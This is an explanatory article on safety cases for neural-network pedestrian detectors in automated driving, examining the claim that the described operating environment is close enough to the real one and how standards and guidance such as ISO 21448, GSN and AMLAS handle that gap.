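# The semantic gap in pedestrian detection: how safety cases argue that the described environment matches the real one

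## What a pedestrian detector is tested on, and what a safety case is

A pedestrian detector is the part of a driver-assistance or automated driving system that finds people in images from the vehicle's cameras. Current detectors are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes more from labelled example images than from rules written by a programmer. A carmaker that wants such a system to drive without a human watching the road has to argue that it is acceptably safe, and engineers set out this argument in a safety case. Much of the evidence consists of test results on images. People choose those images based on a description of the roads where the system will drive, and the description never matches the roads exactly. That mismatch is one form of what safety engineers call the semantic gap, the difference between what people want a system to do in the real world and what its specification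 and data express.

### From a camera image to boxes

The detector receives a camera image as a grid of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. It is usually a convolutional neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, as Gauerhof describes in her doctoral thesis, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*. To train the network, people first draw boxes around the pedestrians in many images. An algorithm then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the "loss", which measures how far the network's output is from the hand-drawn boxes.

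In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) built a detector of a common design. A first block of layers turns the image into maps of visual features at several scales. From these maps, three small output blocks compute a score for whether a pedestrian is centred at each place in the image, the pedestrian's height, and a small correction to the position. The software turns these numbers into bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. One pedestrian usually produces a cluster of overlapping boxes, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that heavily overlap it. Finally, the software discards every box whose score does not exceed a threshold the developers chose.

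A detector's confidence score ranks its boxes, but ordinary training does not guarantee that nine out of ten boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a person. In *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a comparison of two widely used kinds of detector on traffic scenes, one detector reported a non-existent pedestrian in the centre of an image with 89% confidence.

### Missed pedestrians and ghost detections

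To grade a detector, a program compares its boxes with the hand-drawn ones. Agreement to the exact pixel is too much to ask, so the program computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

An IoU above 0.5 usually counts as a match. Suppose the hand-drawn box is 50 pixels wide and 120 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the side. The IoU is 4,800/7,200, or 0.67, so the boxes match. At 20 pixels to the side, the IoU drops to 3,600/8,400, or 0.43. The program then counts the misplaced box as two errors, a false negative (a missed pedestrian) because no box matches the label, and a false positive because the detector's box matches no label.

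For driving, a false positive close to a real pedestrian matters much less than one on an empty stretch of road. Feifel and colleagues therefore set aside the false positives near real pedestrians and call only the remaining ones ghost detections.

The standard measure of missed pedestrians is the miss rate at a confidence threshold $c$, where $TP$ is the number of pedestrians found and $FN$ the number missed:

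$$\mathrm{MR}(c)=\frac{FN(c)}{TP(c)+FN(c)}$$

A detector's miss rate depends heavily on the threshold, so a miss rate reported without one is of little use. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. With the threshold at zero, the general-purpose detector YOLOv12-S missed 5.9% of them. On the same images, it missed 19.8% at a threshold of 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, which its developers had specialised for pedestrians, went from 1.2% to 10.8% over the same range.

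A lower detection threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more false detections. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 networks and tested them on near pedestrians, meaning people in plain view within about 22 metres, the distance they calculated for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a road with poor grip. For each network, they found the highest threshold that still kept misses among these people to a minimum. At that setting, the network with the fewest false detections averaged 0.48 per image. Seven of the 44 networks still missed one of the 348 near pedestrians at a threshold of 0.01, which lets almost every box through.

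After a missed pedestrian, the vehicle may fail to brake and hit the person. After a ghost detection, it may brake hard for no reason and be hit by the car behind. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, add that a single bad frame rarely decides the outcome. If the detector misses an obstacle in one frame and finds it in the next, braking slightly harder makes up for the delay. Harder braking cannot make up for a miss that lasts the whole approach. At 30 km/h, one second of continuous misses uses up 8.3 metres, more than a third of the 22 metres. Miss rates computed image by image do not show whether misses are isolated or consecutive.

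### Why the data act as part of the specification

Engineers normally start safety-critical software from complete written requirements and check the program against them. Nobody has managed to write such requirements for the appearance of a pedestrian. They would have to work on pixel values and cover every posture and kind of clothing, as well as people half hidden behind parked cars. "An upright figure on two legs" does not clearly fit someone pushing a bicycle, and in 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was doing that. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point to evidence that rules capture human categories of this kind only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest. Gauerhof quotes an annex to ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that gives the pedestrian as its example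 of something developers cannot specify in all its varieties.

The labelled images therefore partly serve as the specification. In practice, "pedestrian" comes to mean whatever resembles what the labellers put boxes around. Salay and Czarnecki consider this an inadequate substitute for a written requirement, which can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a training set is finite and is not guaranteed to represent what the vehicle will meet. Dangerous situations are often rare, so a set that mirrors ordinary traffic may contain few of them. Salay and Czarnecki also reviewed the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that about half of the methods, by weight, cannot be used without a specification. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that engineers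 can still read how the program works, which they mostly cannot do with a neural network.

The labels also contain mistakes. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), reviewers checked 600 images from KITTI, a well-known driving dataset, and found that 41.5% of the objects had no label. After careful relabelling, the share was still 11.6%. These figures cover every kind of object, not just pedestrians, and some of the missing ones are presumably tiny or half hidden. An unlabelled pedestrian pushes the network towards treating that person as background during training, and causes a correct detection to be counted as a false positive during testing.

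### Training, validation and test data

Machine-learning developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training data to set the network's weights, and the validation data to choose a version of the network and settings such as the confidence threshold. They use the test data only after these choices are final, to estimate how the network will perform on images that were not used to develop it.

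The separation matters because if a developer tries fifty versions on the same images and keeps the best, some of its lead is luck with those images. From each training run, Feifel and colleagues kept the version with the lowest benchmark error on the validation images of CityPersons, a public pedestrian dataset. They reported their results on those same images, so their miss rates are probably a little too low. They also found that the benchmark score was a poor guide to performance on nearby pedestrians, because smaller and more distant figures dominate it. Outside researchers often cannot use the proper test set because its labels are not public, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues worked with training and validation images.

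Safety engineers and machine-learning developers use the word "validation" differently, which causes confusion. To safety engineers, it means showing with enough confidence that a system will meet its safety targets. In the 2018 safety case for a pedestrian detector that Gauerhof wrote with two colleagues at Bosch, "validation data" are the data that confirm the detector's requirements. A machine-learning developer would more likely call them test data. They must include enough rare, critical situations, but they need not match how often situations occur in real traffic.

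### When a system without faults causes harm

A detector only has to work in the specific conditions its developers set down, called the operational design domain (ODD). Under ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), these can include place, time and surroundings, as well as the state of the vehicle, such as its speed. For example, an ODD might be limited to city streets in daylight, without snow, at speeds of at most 30 km/h.

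ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken circuit or a programming error, both inside and outside that domain. It assumes that the function is safe if everything works as specified. That assumption is risky for a system that has to interpret its surroundings through sensors, and ISO wrote ISO 21448 to deal with the cases where it fails. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

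A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming that can lead to harm even when nothing has broken. ISO recognises two kinds: an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap or error in the requirements, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, and a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes them as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. The two are hard to tell apart in a pedestrian detector because the images serve as part of the specification. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs, the developers may have forgotten to require that it detect them, or they may have required it but trained a network that cannot do so reliably.

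An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign and that moment led to the mistake. A triggering condition alone is not enough to cause harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima trace the full chain: the triggering condition activates the insufficiency, the component produces a wrong output, the vehicle behaves hazardously, and someone gets hurt if the scene contains a person or vehicle to hit and nobody reacts in time.

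Gauerhof and her Bosch colleagues give an example in which weather weakens two sensors at once. On a cold, foggy day, fog blurs the camera image and reduces its contrast, while ice covers the radar. Both sensors still work as designed, so a check of their electronics could find no fault. But if a pedestrian steps onto the road, the detector's score for that person may fall below the threshold, and the radar, which the designers may have counted on as a backup, may return no usable echo. An engineer who treats the two sensors' errors as independent will therefore underestimate the risk. Weather can also make a real fault worse. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes the case of an unstable scanner in fog, a combination that creates irregular, shifting blind spots.

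A newer document, PAS 8800, supplements ISO 21448 for components that use AI. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), the document specifies what developers must achieve but not how to measure and verify it. Developers still have to show that a particular set of tests is good enough.

### The safety case and its notation

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument splits one broad claim into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each directly. A test report is one such piece of evidence, and the safety case explains why it supports the conclusion that the vehicle is safe.

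Readers can easily lose track of those reasons in long prose documents, so researchers at the University of York developed the goal structuring notation (GSN), a diagram language for such arguments, in the early 1990s. Its reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A GSN diagram shows each claim, called a "goal", in a rectangle and each reference to a piece of evidence, called a "solution", in a circle. A "context" box states the conditions under which a claim should hold.

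An invented example has three parts. The rectangle at the top contains the goal, "The detector finds every unobscured pedestrian within 22 metres." The box beside it contains the context, "City streets in daylight, at up to 30 km/h." The circle below contains "Test results for 348 labelled pedestrians." A solid-headed arrow from the goal to the circle means "supported by". A hollow-headed arrow from the goal to the context box means "in the context of".

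Larger diagrams split the top goal into sub-goals and add more shapes. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how the sub-goals together support the goal above them. An "assumption", in an oval marked A, is a statement deliberately left without support, for instance that all credible hazards have been identified. Critics of a safety case do well to look at the assumptions first. A "justification", in an oval marked J, gives the reason for a choice.

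SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The solid arrow in the example is only an assertion that 348 pedestrians are enough. Suppose the detector found all 348, and suppose they were a random, independent sample of the people on the streets that the context box describes. A detector that misses a fraction $p$ of such people would pass this test with probability $(1-p)^{348}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.9%. So even under these favourable assumptions, the evidence cannot support the word "every" in the goal. In practice the evidence is weaker, because developers do not draw their images at random from the streets where the vehicle will later drive.

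## The claim that the described environment is close enough to the real one

In 2018, Gauerhof, Peter Munk and Simon Burton published their safety case for a pedestrian detector under the title *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*. One of its goals is the claim "Discrepancy between physical environment and description of environment is sufficiently small", meaning that the developers' written description of the streets is close enough to the real streets. They placed this goal in a branch of the argument called "semantic gap", a term engineers had been using for a few years, though not always with the same meaning.

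### Where the term comes from

In *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues (2015) examined how engineers turn a broad safety goal into detailed requirements. Part of an automated vehicle's task is defined only implicitly, and the system is more complex than a conventional one, so it is harder to argue at each phase of work under ISO 26262 that the safety requirements are complete and correct. They called this an increasing semantic gap, recommended more refinement steps, and wanted ISO 26262 amended to prescribe them.

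Deriving a requirement from a goal in a single step can hide an assumption, as an invented example shows. A developer starts from the goal that the vehicle must not hit pedestrians, and derives the requirement that the detector find every person at least 50 pixels tall. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, an adult of 1.70 metres standing 22 metres away is 77 pixels tall, so the requirement looks more than adequate. But a one-metre child at the same distance is only 45 pixels tall, so a detector can meet the requirement perfectly and still miss the child. The developer was thinking of adults and never wrote that down. An intermediate step that stated the smallest body height would have exposed the assumption.

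Gauerhof, Munk and Burton took the term "semantic gap" from Bergenhem and colleagues, and read it as the use of implicit knowledge about whether the safety goals are met. They adapted it to machine learning by applying it to claims about the relevance of the references behind the training, test and validation data. Bergenhem and colleagues use the term for a gap between one level of requirements and the next, whereas the 2018 claim is about the gap between the described environment and the real one.

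*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term more broadly than the 2018 safety case. It defines the semantic gap as the gap between intended and specified functionality, which arises when people's implicit intentions are more diverse than the explicit specification. The 2018 safety case defines *underspecification* in almost exactly this way and treats it as a separate source of risk. Burton is an author of both papers, so readers cannot assume that even one author uses the term consistently.

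Burton and colleagues trace their gap to the complexity and unpredictability of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. They argue that machine learning only moves the problem, because developers still have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention without a full specification to compare it with.

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) define the terms differently again in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*. An open context is an environment, such as a public street, that has endlessly many features and interactions and keeps changing. Nobody can describe it completely, so developers always work with a simplified model. Whenever they derive one representation from another, such as a requirement from an idea or a program from a requirement, the result is valid only under certain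 assumptions. Poddey and colleagues call the possible mismatch a "deductive gap" and use "semantic gap" only when the representations are linguistic. Their "specification gap", the difference between what a specification leads to in practice and what people implicitly wanted, is closest to what Burton and colleagues mean by a semantic gap.

These definitions go with different remedies. Bergenhem and colleagues want more refinement steps. According to Burton and colleagues, developers currently narrow the gap by restricting where and how the vehicle drives, for example to certain stretches of motorway in limited weather with no overtaking, or to a part of a city for which they have detailed maps and validation data. Poddey and colleagues want developers to write down every assumption and provide evidence for each one. None of these remedies measures how closely a description matches the real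 street, although the 2018 claim seems to call for such a measurement.

### The goal tree of 2018

The top goal of the safety case is that the machine-learning function meets its intended functionality. Gauerhof and her colleagues support it by arguing that the developers have sufficiently reduced three causes of functional insufficiencies. Underspecification and the semantic gap are two of them. The other is the deductive gap, which here means that developers relied on invalid assumptions, so that the network may, for instance, have learned the wrong features. The branch on the semantic gap looks like this, with the evidence numbered as in the original:

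- **Goal:** reduce the risk due to the semantic gap
  - **Sub-goal:** the classes of pedestrian are sufficiently well described
  - **Sub-goal:** the required accuracy of location is sufficiently well described
  - **Sub-goal:** the discrepancy between the environment and its description is sufficiently small
    - 15: evaluation of the similarity between reality and the specification of the validation data
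    - 16: degradation modes
    - 17: pre-processing of the input
    - 10: run-time monitoring

Pre-processing takes place before detection. If the developers know that the detector performs poorly on images with very low contrast, the software can recognise such images and suspend classification. Run-time monitoring checks during the drive whether the assumptions about the environment still hold. An alarm can mean that the vehicle is somewhere it was not adequately trained for, or that the trained function contains errors. Run-time monitoring is numbered out of sequence because it also supports a claim in the underspecification branch. A degradation mode is a cautious way of driving that the vehicle adopts if, for example, the detector finds an object but gives it a low confidence score.

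The branches depend on each other, as Gauerhof and her colleagues illustrate with a firefighter. Suppose nobody thinks of firefighters when writing the specification. The people who collect the images then have no reason to look for any, so the network isn't trained on people in helmets and heavy coats and may not recognise a firefighter on the road. The test images follow the same specification, so they probably contain no firefighters either, and the test results don't show the problem.

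### What "sufficiently small" leaves open

Other parts of the safety case use letters in place of missing numbers, which a developer can fill in. The detector must produce fewer than W1 false positives and W2 false negatives per 1,000 frames, and its boxes must lie within C1 pixels of the true position vertically and C2 horizontally. The safety case has no such placeholder for the discrepancy between the environment and its description, and it gives no unit or measurable quantity for it.

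They also carried out no evaluation, arguing that the results would depend on one particular environment, task and system and would not represent a general approach. This is reasonable for a paper that proposes a structure, but it means that the evidence circles in the diagram list activities that someone still has to perform.

Gauerhof and her colleagues acknowledge that they leave two claims unjustified. The first is that dealing with underspecification, the semantic gap and the deductive gap is enough to support the top goal. The second is an assumption in the deductive-gap branch, that the intended functionality is "well understood and described". The second omission matters more here, because that branch contains most of the evidence about training and testing the network, yet it depends on an assumption that the other two branches are supposed to establish. If the description is poor,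 the assumption is false and good test results are much weaker evidence.

In her 2022 thesis, Gauerhof repeated the sub-goal almost unchanged and left acceptance criteria for components such as the detector to future research.

All four kinds of evidence can miss the firefighter. A similarity evaluation that compares weather, light and types of road finds no mismatch. Pre-processing checks for poor images, and this one may be sharp. A monitor that checks the assumptions about the environment registers daylight and a dry city street, as expected. The degradation mode in the example above is triggered only by an object with a low confidence score, so if the detector does not find the firefighter, the vehicle keeps its speed. A finer comparison or a more sensitive monitor might catch the case, but nothing in the goal tree requires one.

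### From the world to the description, to the data, and back

The sub-goal refers only to the environment and its description. But developers train and test a network on images, so the argument must link the world to the description, the description to the data, and the data back to the world.

Whether a description is close enough to the real world depends partly on the sensors of the system that will use it. Poddey and colleagues point out that metal structures may matter to a radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant unless some sensor responds to it. Developers can improve the match by writing a fuller description or by letting the vehicle drive in fewer places. Simply leaving things out of the description makes the match worse. Burton and colleagues discuss an experimental system that advises doctors on fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition caused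 by infection. The system works only from electronic records, which lack much of what a doctor notices at the bedside, so it might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

The step from the description to the data is the easiest to check, because the developers have both and can count the images for each combination of conditions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a detector for 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, there are 16,856 combinations, and a program can list the ones that have no images. Even if the data cover every combination, the detector may still fail in a condition that the description leaves out.

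The link back to the world rests on a comparison between the images and what vehicles record on the road. This link would hold automatically if the first two were perfect. Since they are not, the comparison is a valuable check, but only if it is independent. Poddey and colleagues warn that developers usually derive their tests, and interpret the results, with the same simplified model of reality that they used to build the system. A test can then appear to confirm a false assumption. They call this a "misleading argument" and consider it much worse than missing evidence. A comparison limited to the weather, light and road types in the specification has this defect, because it would confirm that the data match the road even if the data contained no firefighters.

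Read literally, evidence 15 covers only the link from the world to the description, because it compares reality with the *specification* of the validation data. Nobody can compute a distance between the real world and a written description, so in practice people compare road recordings with the validation images, or count the conditions in the recordings and compare the counts with those the specification calls for. If they find a difference, they still have to work out which link failed. If the specification asks for rain but the image set lacks it, the set needs more images. If the specification never mentioned firefighters, collecting more images under it is unlikely to help. Poddey and colleagues point out more generally that once a development step has dropped something relevant, later steps that build only on its result cannot restore it. The developers have to return to the step where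 they lost it.

### Why the claim should be about risk

The size of a discrepancy between the described environment and the real one does not determine how much risk it adds. Suppose that 50% of the validation images show dry roads, compared with 70% of the pedestrian encounters on the real route. If the detector works equally well on wet and dry roads, this discrepancy of 20 percentage points adds no risk. Now suppose that one in 100,000 pedestrians is a firefighter in full gear and that the validation images contain none. This discrepancy is a thousandth of a percentage point, but if the detector misses every such firefighter, any who step in front of the vehicle are in danger.

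A simple formula shows where each kind of evidence has its effect. Let $p(c)$ be the share of real encounters with pedestrians that take place in condition $c$, $m(c)$ the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian for long enough to matter, and $h(c)$ the average harm that follows such a miss. The expected harm per encounter is

$$R=\sum_c p(c)\,m(c)\,h(c)$$

In the validation data, the conditions have different shares, $q(c)$. Similarity evidence concerns the discrepancy between $p$ and $q$. This discrepancy matters because an ordinary test result weights the miss rates, $m(c)$, by $q$, whereas the risk depends on $p$. Where $q(c)$ is zero, the test provides no direct information about $m(c)$.

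The other evidence mostly affects different parts of the formula. Pre-processing that restores an image's contrast may lower $m(c)$. It may also reduce the discrepancy that the detector faces, by making the image more like those in the validation data. Suspending classification, the example that Gauerhof and her colleagues give, finds no additional pedestrians, but it lets the planning software treat the road ahead as unchecked instead of empty, and slow down. Slower driving reduces $h(c)$, because the vehicle can stop sooner and hits less hard if it fails to stop. A degradation mode changes $p$ only if it takes the vehicle out of the condition, for instance by parking until the fog lifts. Monitoring affects the formula only if it triggers another measure.

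So three of the four kinds of evidence can succeed without reducing the discrepancy. They fit much better under the claim that *within the stated operating conditions, the difference between the real environment and its description does not raise the risk above the accepted level.* This wording also suits the rest of the tree, since the goal directly above is about reducing risk, and Gauerhof and her colleagues introduce pre-processing and degradation modes as measures to reduce risk.

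Poddey and colleagues include both ideas in their formal condition for a valid system. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\bar T\approx T^{\dagger}\quad\text{and}\quad T^{\dagger}\in V$$

Here $\bar T$ stands for what the developers believe about the purpose, the environment and the system, and $T^{\dagger}$ for what is actually true. $V$ is the set of solutions that cause no unacceptable loss. The first part of the condition requires the belief to be close enough to the facts, and the second requires the facts to be acceptable. Both must also hold up under stress. Developers cannot check the condition directly, because they have no direct access to $T^{\dagger}$ or $V$. Poddey and colleagues propose that developers instead argue that their assumptions are valid, and constrain the system to stay away from states that could lead to unacceptable losses.

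The new wording has two drawbacks. Hawkins and colleagues observe that developers generally cannot measure a trained model's risk directly, so they have to translate risk into quantities such as miss rates, and that translation can be wrong. The wording might also tempt developers to rely on cautious driving and skip the comparison with the road. The firefighter example is a good reason not to, since the vehicle becomes cautious only when something triggers it. The safety case still needs the size of the discrepancy, but as evidence rather than as the claim.

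### What later guidance asks of developers

AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, describes how to build a machine-learning component and its safety case in parallel. It cites *Mind the Gaps* for the semantic gap and divides the 2018 sub-goal between two stages of work. In the data stage, developers must consider the gap between their samples and the real operating environment. If they add simulated images, they should identify how these differ from reality and show that the differences are not material to safety. Reused data need the same scrutiny. Hawkins and colleagues mention JAAD, a public set of street videos that Gauerhof also used. It has extensive pedestrian labels but a limited range of crossing types, so a developer may have to justify using it for the intended roads.

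In the deployment stage, developers have to monitor the key assumptions about the environment throughout operation and have a response ready in case one fails. The argument contains one goal for sufficient monitoring and another for an acceptable response, such as safe degraded operation. This is better than the 2018 goal tree, which lists monitoring and degradation modes side by side but doesn't connect an alarm to an action.

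Even when a car can detect that it has left the described environment, it can be hard to provide a response. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, and the car hands control back to a human driver when a sensor detects too little light. Gauerhof and her colleagues rule out an immediate fallback of this kind for highly automated driving, where no human is permanently watching the road.

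AMLAS also requires verification data whose details the developers do not know. The people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail. This makes a misleading argument less likely, although two teams that start from the same description can both overlook the same kind of pedestrian, such as a firefighter. AMLAS sets no threshold for the semantic gap. It takes acceptable risk targets from the safety work on the whole system and explicitly assumes that the safety requirements passed down to the component are correct.

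Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both AMLAS and *Mind the Gaps*, and Burton and Gauerhof reviewed a draft of AMLAS. The similarity between AMLAS and the earlier papers is therefore not independent confirmation that they are right.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, similarly separates the system from the component. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), developers must have analysed the safety of the whole system and written system-level requirements before the AI safety work begins. The document requires traceability from those requirements to the AI-specific ones, but again specifies no method. It also calls for developers to monitor the AI's performance throughout the system's life. The 2018 claim involves both levels, because the description of the environment comes from the system level and the images belong to the AI work.

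Two other documents, UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 (2025), deal with automated vehicles more generally. UL 4600 makes the safety case the most important work product, according to Gauerhof, and treats machine learning as one of many components that must function safely. ISO/TS 5083 addresses the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. A claim about the images used for one detector is a small part of what either document covers.

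### Is the gap a problem of AI?

Nolte and colleagues argue that engineers blame AI for difficulties that any automated vehicle would have on a public street. They propose separating uncertainty caused by the open context from uncertainty specific to AI. They use a three-layer model by Burton and Herd (2023), which has the task and the space of possible inputs in the outer layer, the data in the middle layer, and the trained model at the centre. Nolte and colleagues regard only the two inner layers as specific to AI.

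In their example, an automated vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step into the road. The developers never specified that there can be hidden areas with people in them. A conventional program built to the same specification could drive too fast here just as a neural network could, so the flaw is not specific to AI. The AI-specific consequence is that the developers later add a requirement for the training data to contain labelled hidden areas.

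On this view, ordinary systems engineering covers the link from the world to the description, and only the link from the description to the data is specific to AI. A practical advantage is that one analysis of the environment can serve several standards. Nolte and colleagues rely on monitoring vehicles in the field to check the description against the world. If developers find that their assumptions do not hold and they have underestimated the risk, they have to reassess it and update the system, and in severe cases ground the fleet until they have dealt with the problem.

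The separation works well for hidden pedestrians, which engineers can foresee by thinking about streets. It is harder to maintain for weaknesses specific to a detector. Nolte and colleagues want the first analysis of the environment to be independent of any particular technology, but as the radar example shows, which features of the environment matter depends on the technology. If a certain network tends to miss people in reflective coats, its developers will probably discover this only by testing that network. They would then have to add reflective coats to a description that was supposed to be independent of technology. Gauerhof recommends that developers add a newly found triggering condition to the ODD once they have evaluated it, and that a safety expert check how the change affects the safety argument.

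## Writing down the environment: from operating conditions to data requirements

Developers describe the environment in stages. They start with a task the vehicle must perform, list the conditions in which it must perform it, work out what the detector must achieve in those conditions, and then decide which images they need. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through these stages for the single task of stopping at a pedestrian crossing.

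### From a safety goal to a set of images

The study contains seventeen numbered requirements. The one about distance can be followed from top to bottom:

1. Safety goal for the car: stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.
2. ODD: roads in the United Kingdom, in daylight, in variable weather.
3. Requirement on the detector: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, identify the pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct positions.
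4. Requirement on the data: include a sufficient range of distances from the crossing, up to the distance at which the car has to decide.
5. Images: street videos from the public dataset JAAD, most of which show pedestrians very close to the car.

The first three lines would also apply to a hand-coded detector. The fourth line exists only because the detector learns from images, and it lets the developers see that the images in the fifth are unsuitable.

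In *Bounding the open context* (University of York, 2020), Burton describes how developers derive safety goals. They define a use case, such as hands-free driving between two motorway exits, and consult standards, laws and public expectations to decide how safe it has to be. They then list scenarios, for example entering a tunnel in the rain in steady traffic. For each scenario they identify the hazards and set a safety goal, with a criterion for meeting it. Burton concedes that this procedure deals only with known properties of the environment. He recommends starting with a few scenarios and adding more as experience grows.

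A narrow ODD is shorter to describe, but each restriction has drawbacks. A car limited to good light must measure the light constantly and hand control back to a person more often, which Burton considers inherently risky.

The vocabulary for describing ODDs has had a British specification, PAS 1883, since 2020 and an international one, ISO 34503, since 2023. An ODD lists conditions but usually leaves out what the vehicle must be able to do in them. For example, "UK roads in daylight" doesn't specify whether the car must expect people to cross between crossings. Gauerhof and colleagues answered this question for their example by assuming that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a separate catalogue of behaviours to supply what the ODD omits.

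### Checking the numbers

The 50 metres is supposed to be the distance a car needs for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that braking on a damp road slows the car by about 20 km/h per second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and covers 25 metres, half the stated distance. Fifty metres would fit gentler braking of 10 km/h per second, or the assumed braking after a delay of 1.5 seconds. The discrepancy is on the safe side, but the data requirement takes its distance from this figure, so an underestimate would have left distant pedestrians out of the image specification.

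The study defines "close to the crossing" as within one metre. It cautiously treats everyone in that zone as about to cross, but it also assumes that no one outside the zone will cross before the car arrives, which is not cautious. A car at 60 km/h covers 50 metres in three seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than four metres in that time, so a person three metres away when the car has to decide can be on the crossing when it arrives. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest predicting pedestrians' paths, but only as a way to avoid unnecessary stops.

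Two further requirements refine the first. The detector should not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame out of five, and it must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. The camera delivers 30 frames per second, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame, so an isolated miss does no harm. But the limit on misses can be read in two ways. If "one in five" is an average over a three-second approach, the detector may miss 18 of 90 frames, all of them consecutive, while the car travels ten metres. If the limit applies to every run of five frames, two misses in a row break it. The second reading fits the justification better, and a developer would have to state it explicitly.

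The remaining detector requirements concern robustness. The detector must perform as required in every situation within the ODD and keep doing so despite defined component failures. The study excludes the goal of avoiding needless stops, so none of its requirements limits the number of ghost detections.

### Four properties of the data

To turn these requirements into requirements on images, Gauerhof and colleagues use four properties from earlier work by Ashmore and others.

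Data are *relevant* if they belong to the task. Each image must show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint, the crossings and pedestrians must be of kinds found in the UK, and the camera and its position must resemble those on the car. Lenses differ in how they distort an image and darken its corners, and a network trained on images from one lens may do worse on images from another.

Data are *complete* if they cover the conditions in the ODD. Completeness has five requirements, which concern the surroundings, the pedestrians, the distances, how much of a pedestrian is hidden, and the effects of failures such as a scratched lens.

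*Accurate* data have correct labels. Annotators must have labelled every pedestrian with a box that contains the whole person and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the tightest possible box. If a box cuts off an arm, a detector can appear to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it does not. Very large boxes would avoid this problem but would mark free road as occupied.

*Balanced* data contain comparable numbers of examples for each relevant class and feature. Developers who balance a dataset deliberately depart from the frequencies on the road, which complicates any statistical comparison between the dataset and the real environment.

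The requirements on the detector contain numbers, whereas all five completeness requirements call for a "sufficient range". The 2018 claim, several levels higher, also leaves "sufficient" undefined. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, try to replace such words with measurable limits that developers can trace to the safety requirements, as called for in ISO/PAS 8800. One of their sample requirements calls for at least 10,000 fully labelled images. Another calls for labelled pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden, which they test with values just below, at and just above the limit.

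A numerical requirement is easy to check but can still be wrong. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would meet the 70% limit on occlusion. Adding people who are 80% hidden would make the dataset fail, although it would then be more useful for finding out when the detector stops working. The requirement also needs a lower limit or, better, a minimum number of pedestrians at each level of occlusion.

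### What JAAD lacked

Gauerhof and colleagues then compared JAAD with their list. The videos come from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe, and 25 videos show designated or signalised crossings.

| Property | What the images had to cover | What JAAD contained |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | UK crossings | No UK locations, and no pelican crossings (a British type with push-button signals) |
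| Relevant | People who use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, no range of skin colours, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
| Relevant | A similar camera in a similar position | Compatible resolution, nearly the same position |
| Complete | Weather and light | Rain and snow, but no fog and no sunset |
| Complete | Pedestrians | Various ages, heights and walking speeds, groups of up to 11, nobody running |
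| Complete | Distances up to 50 metres | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car |
| Complete | Partly hidden pedestrians | Some, for example behind gates or the car in front |
| Complete | Effects of component failures | None |
| Accurate | Correct labels and boxes | Little information on how anyone checked them |
| Balanced | Comparable numbers per feature | No control over the numbers |

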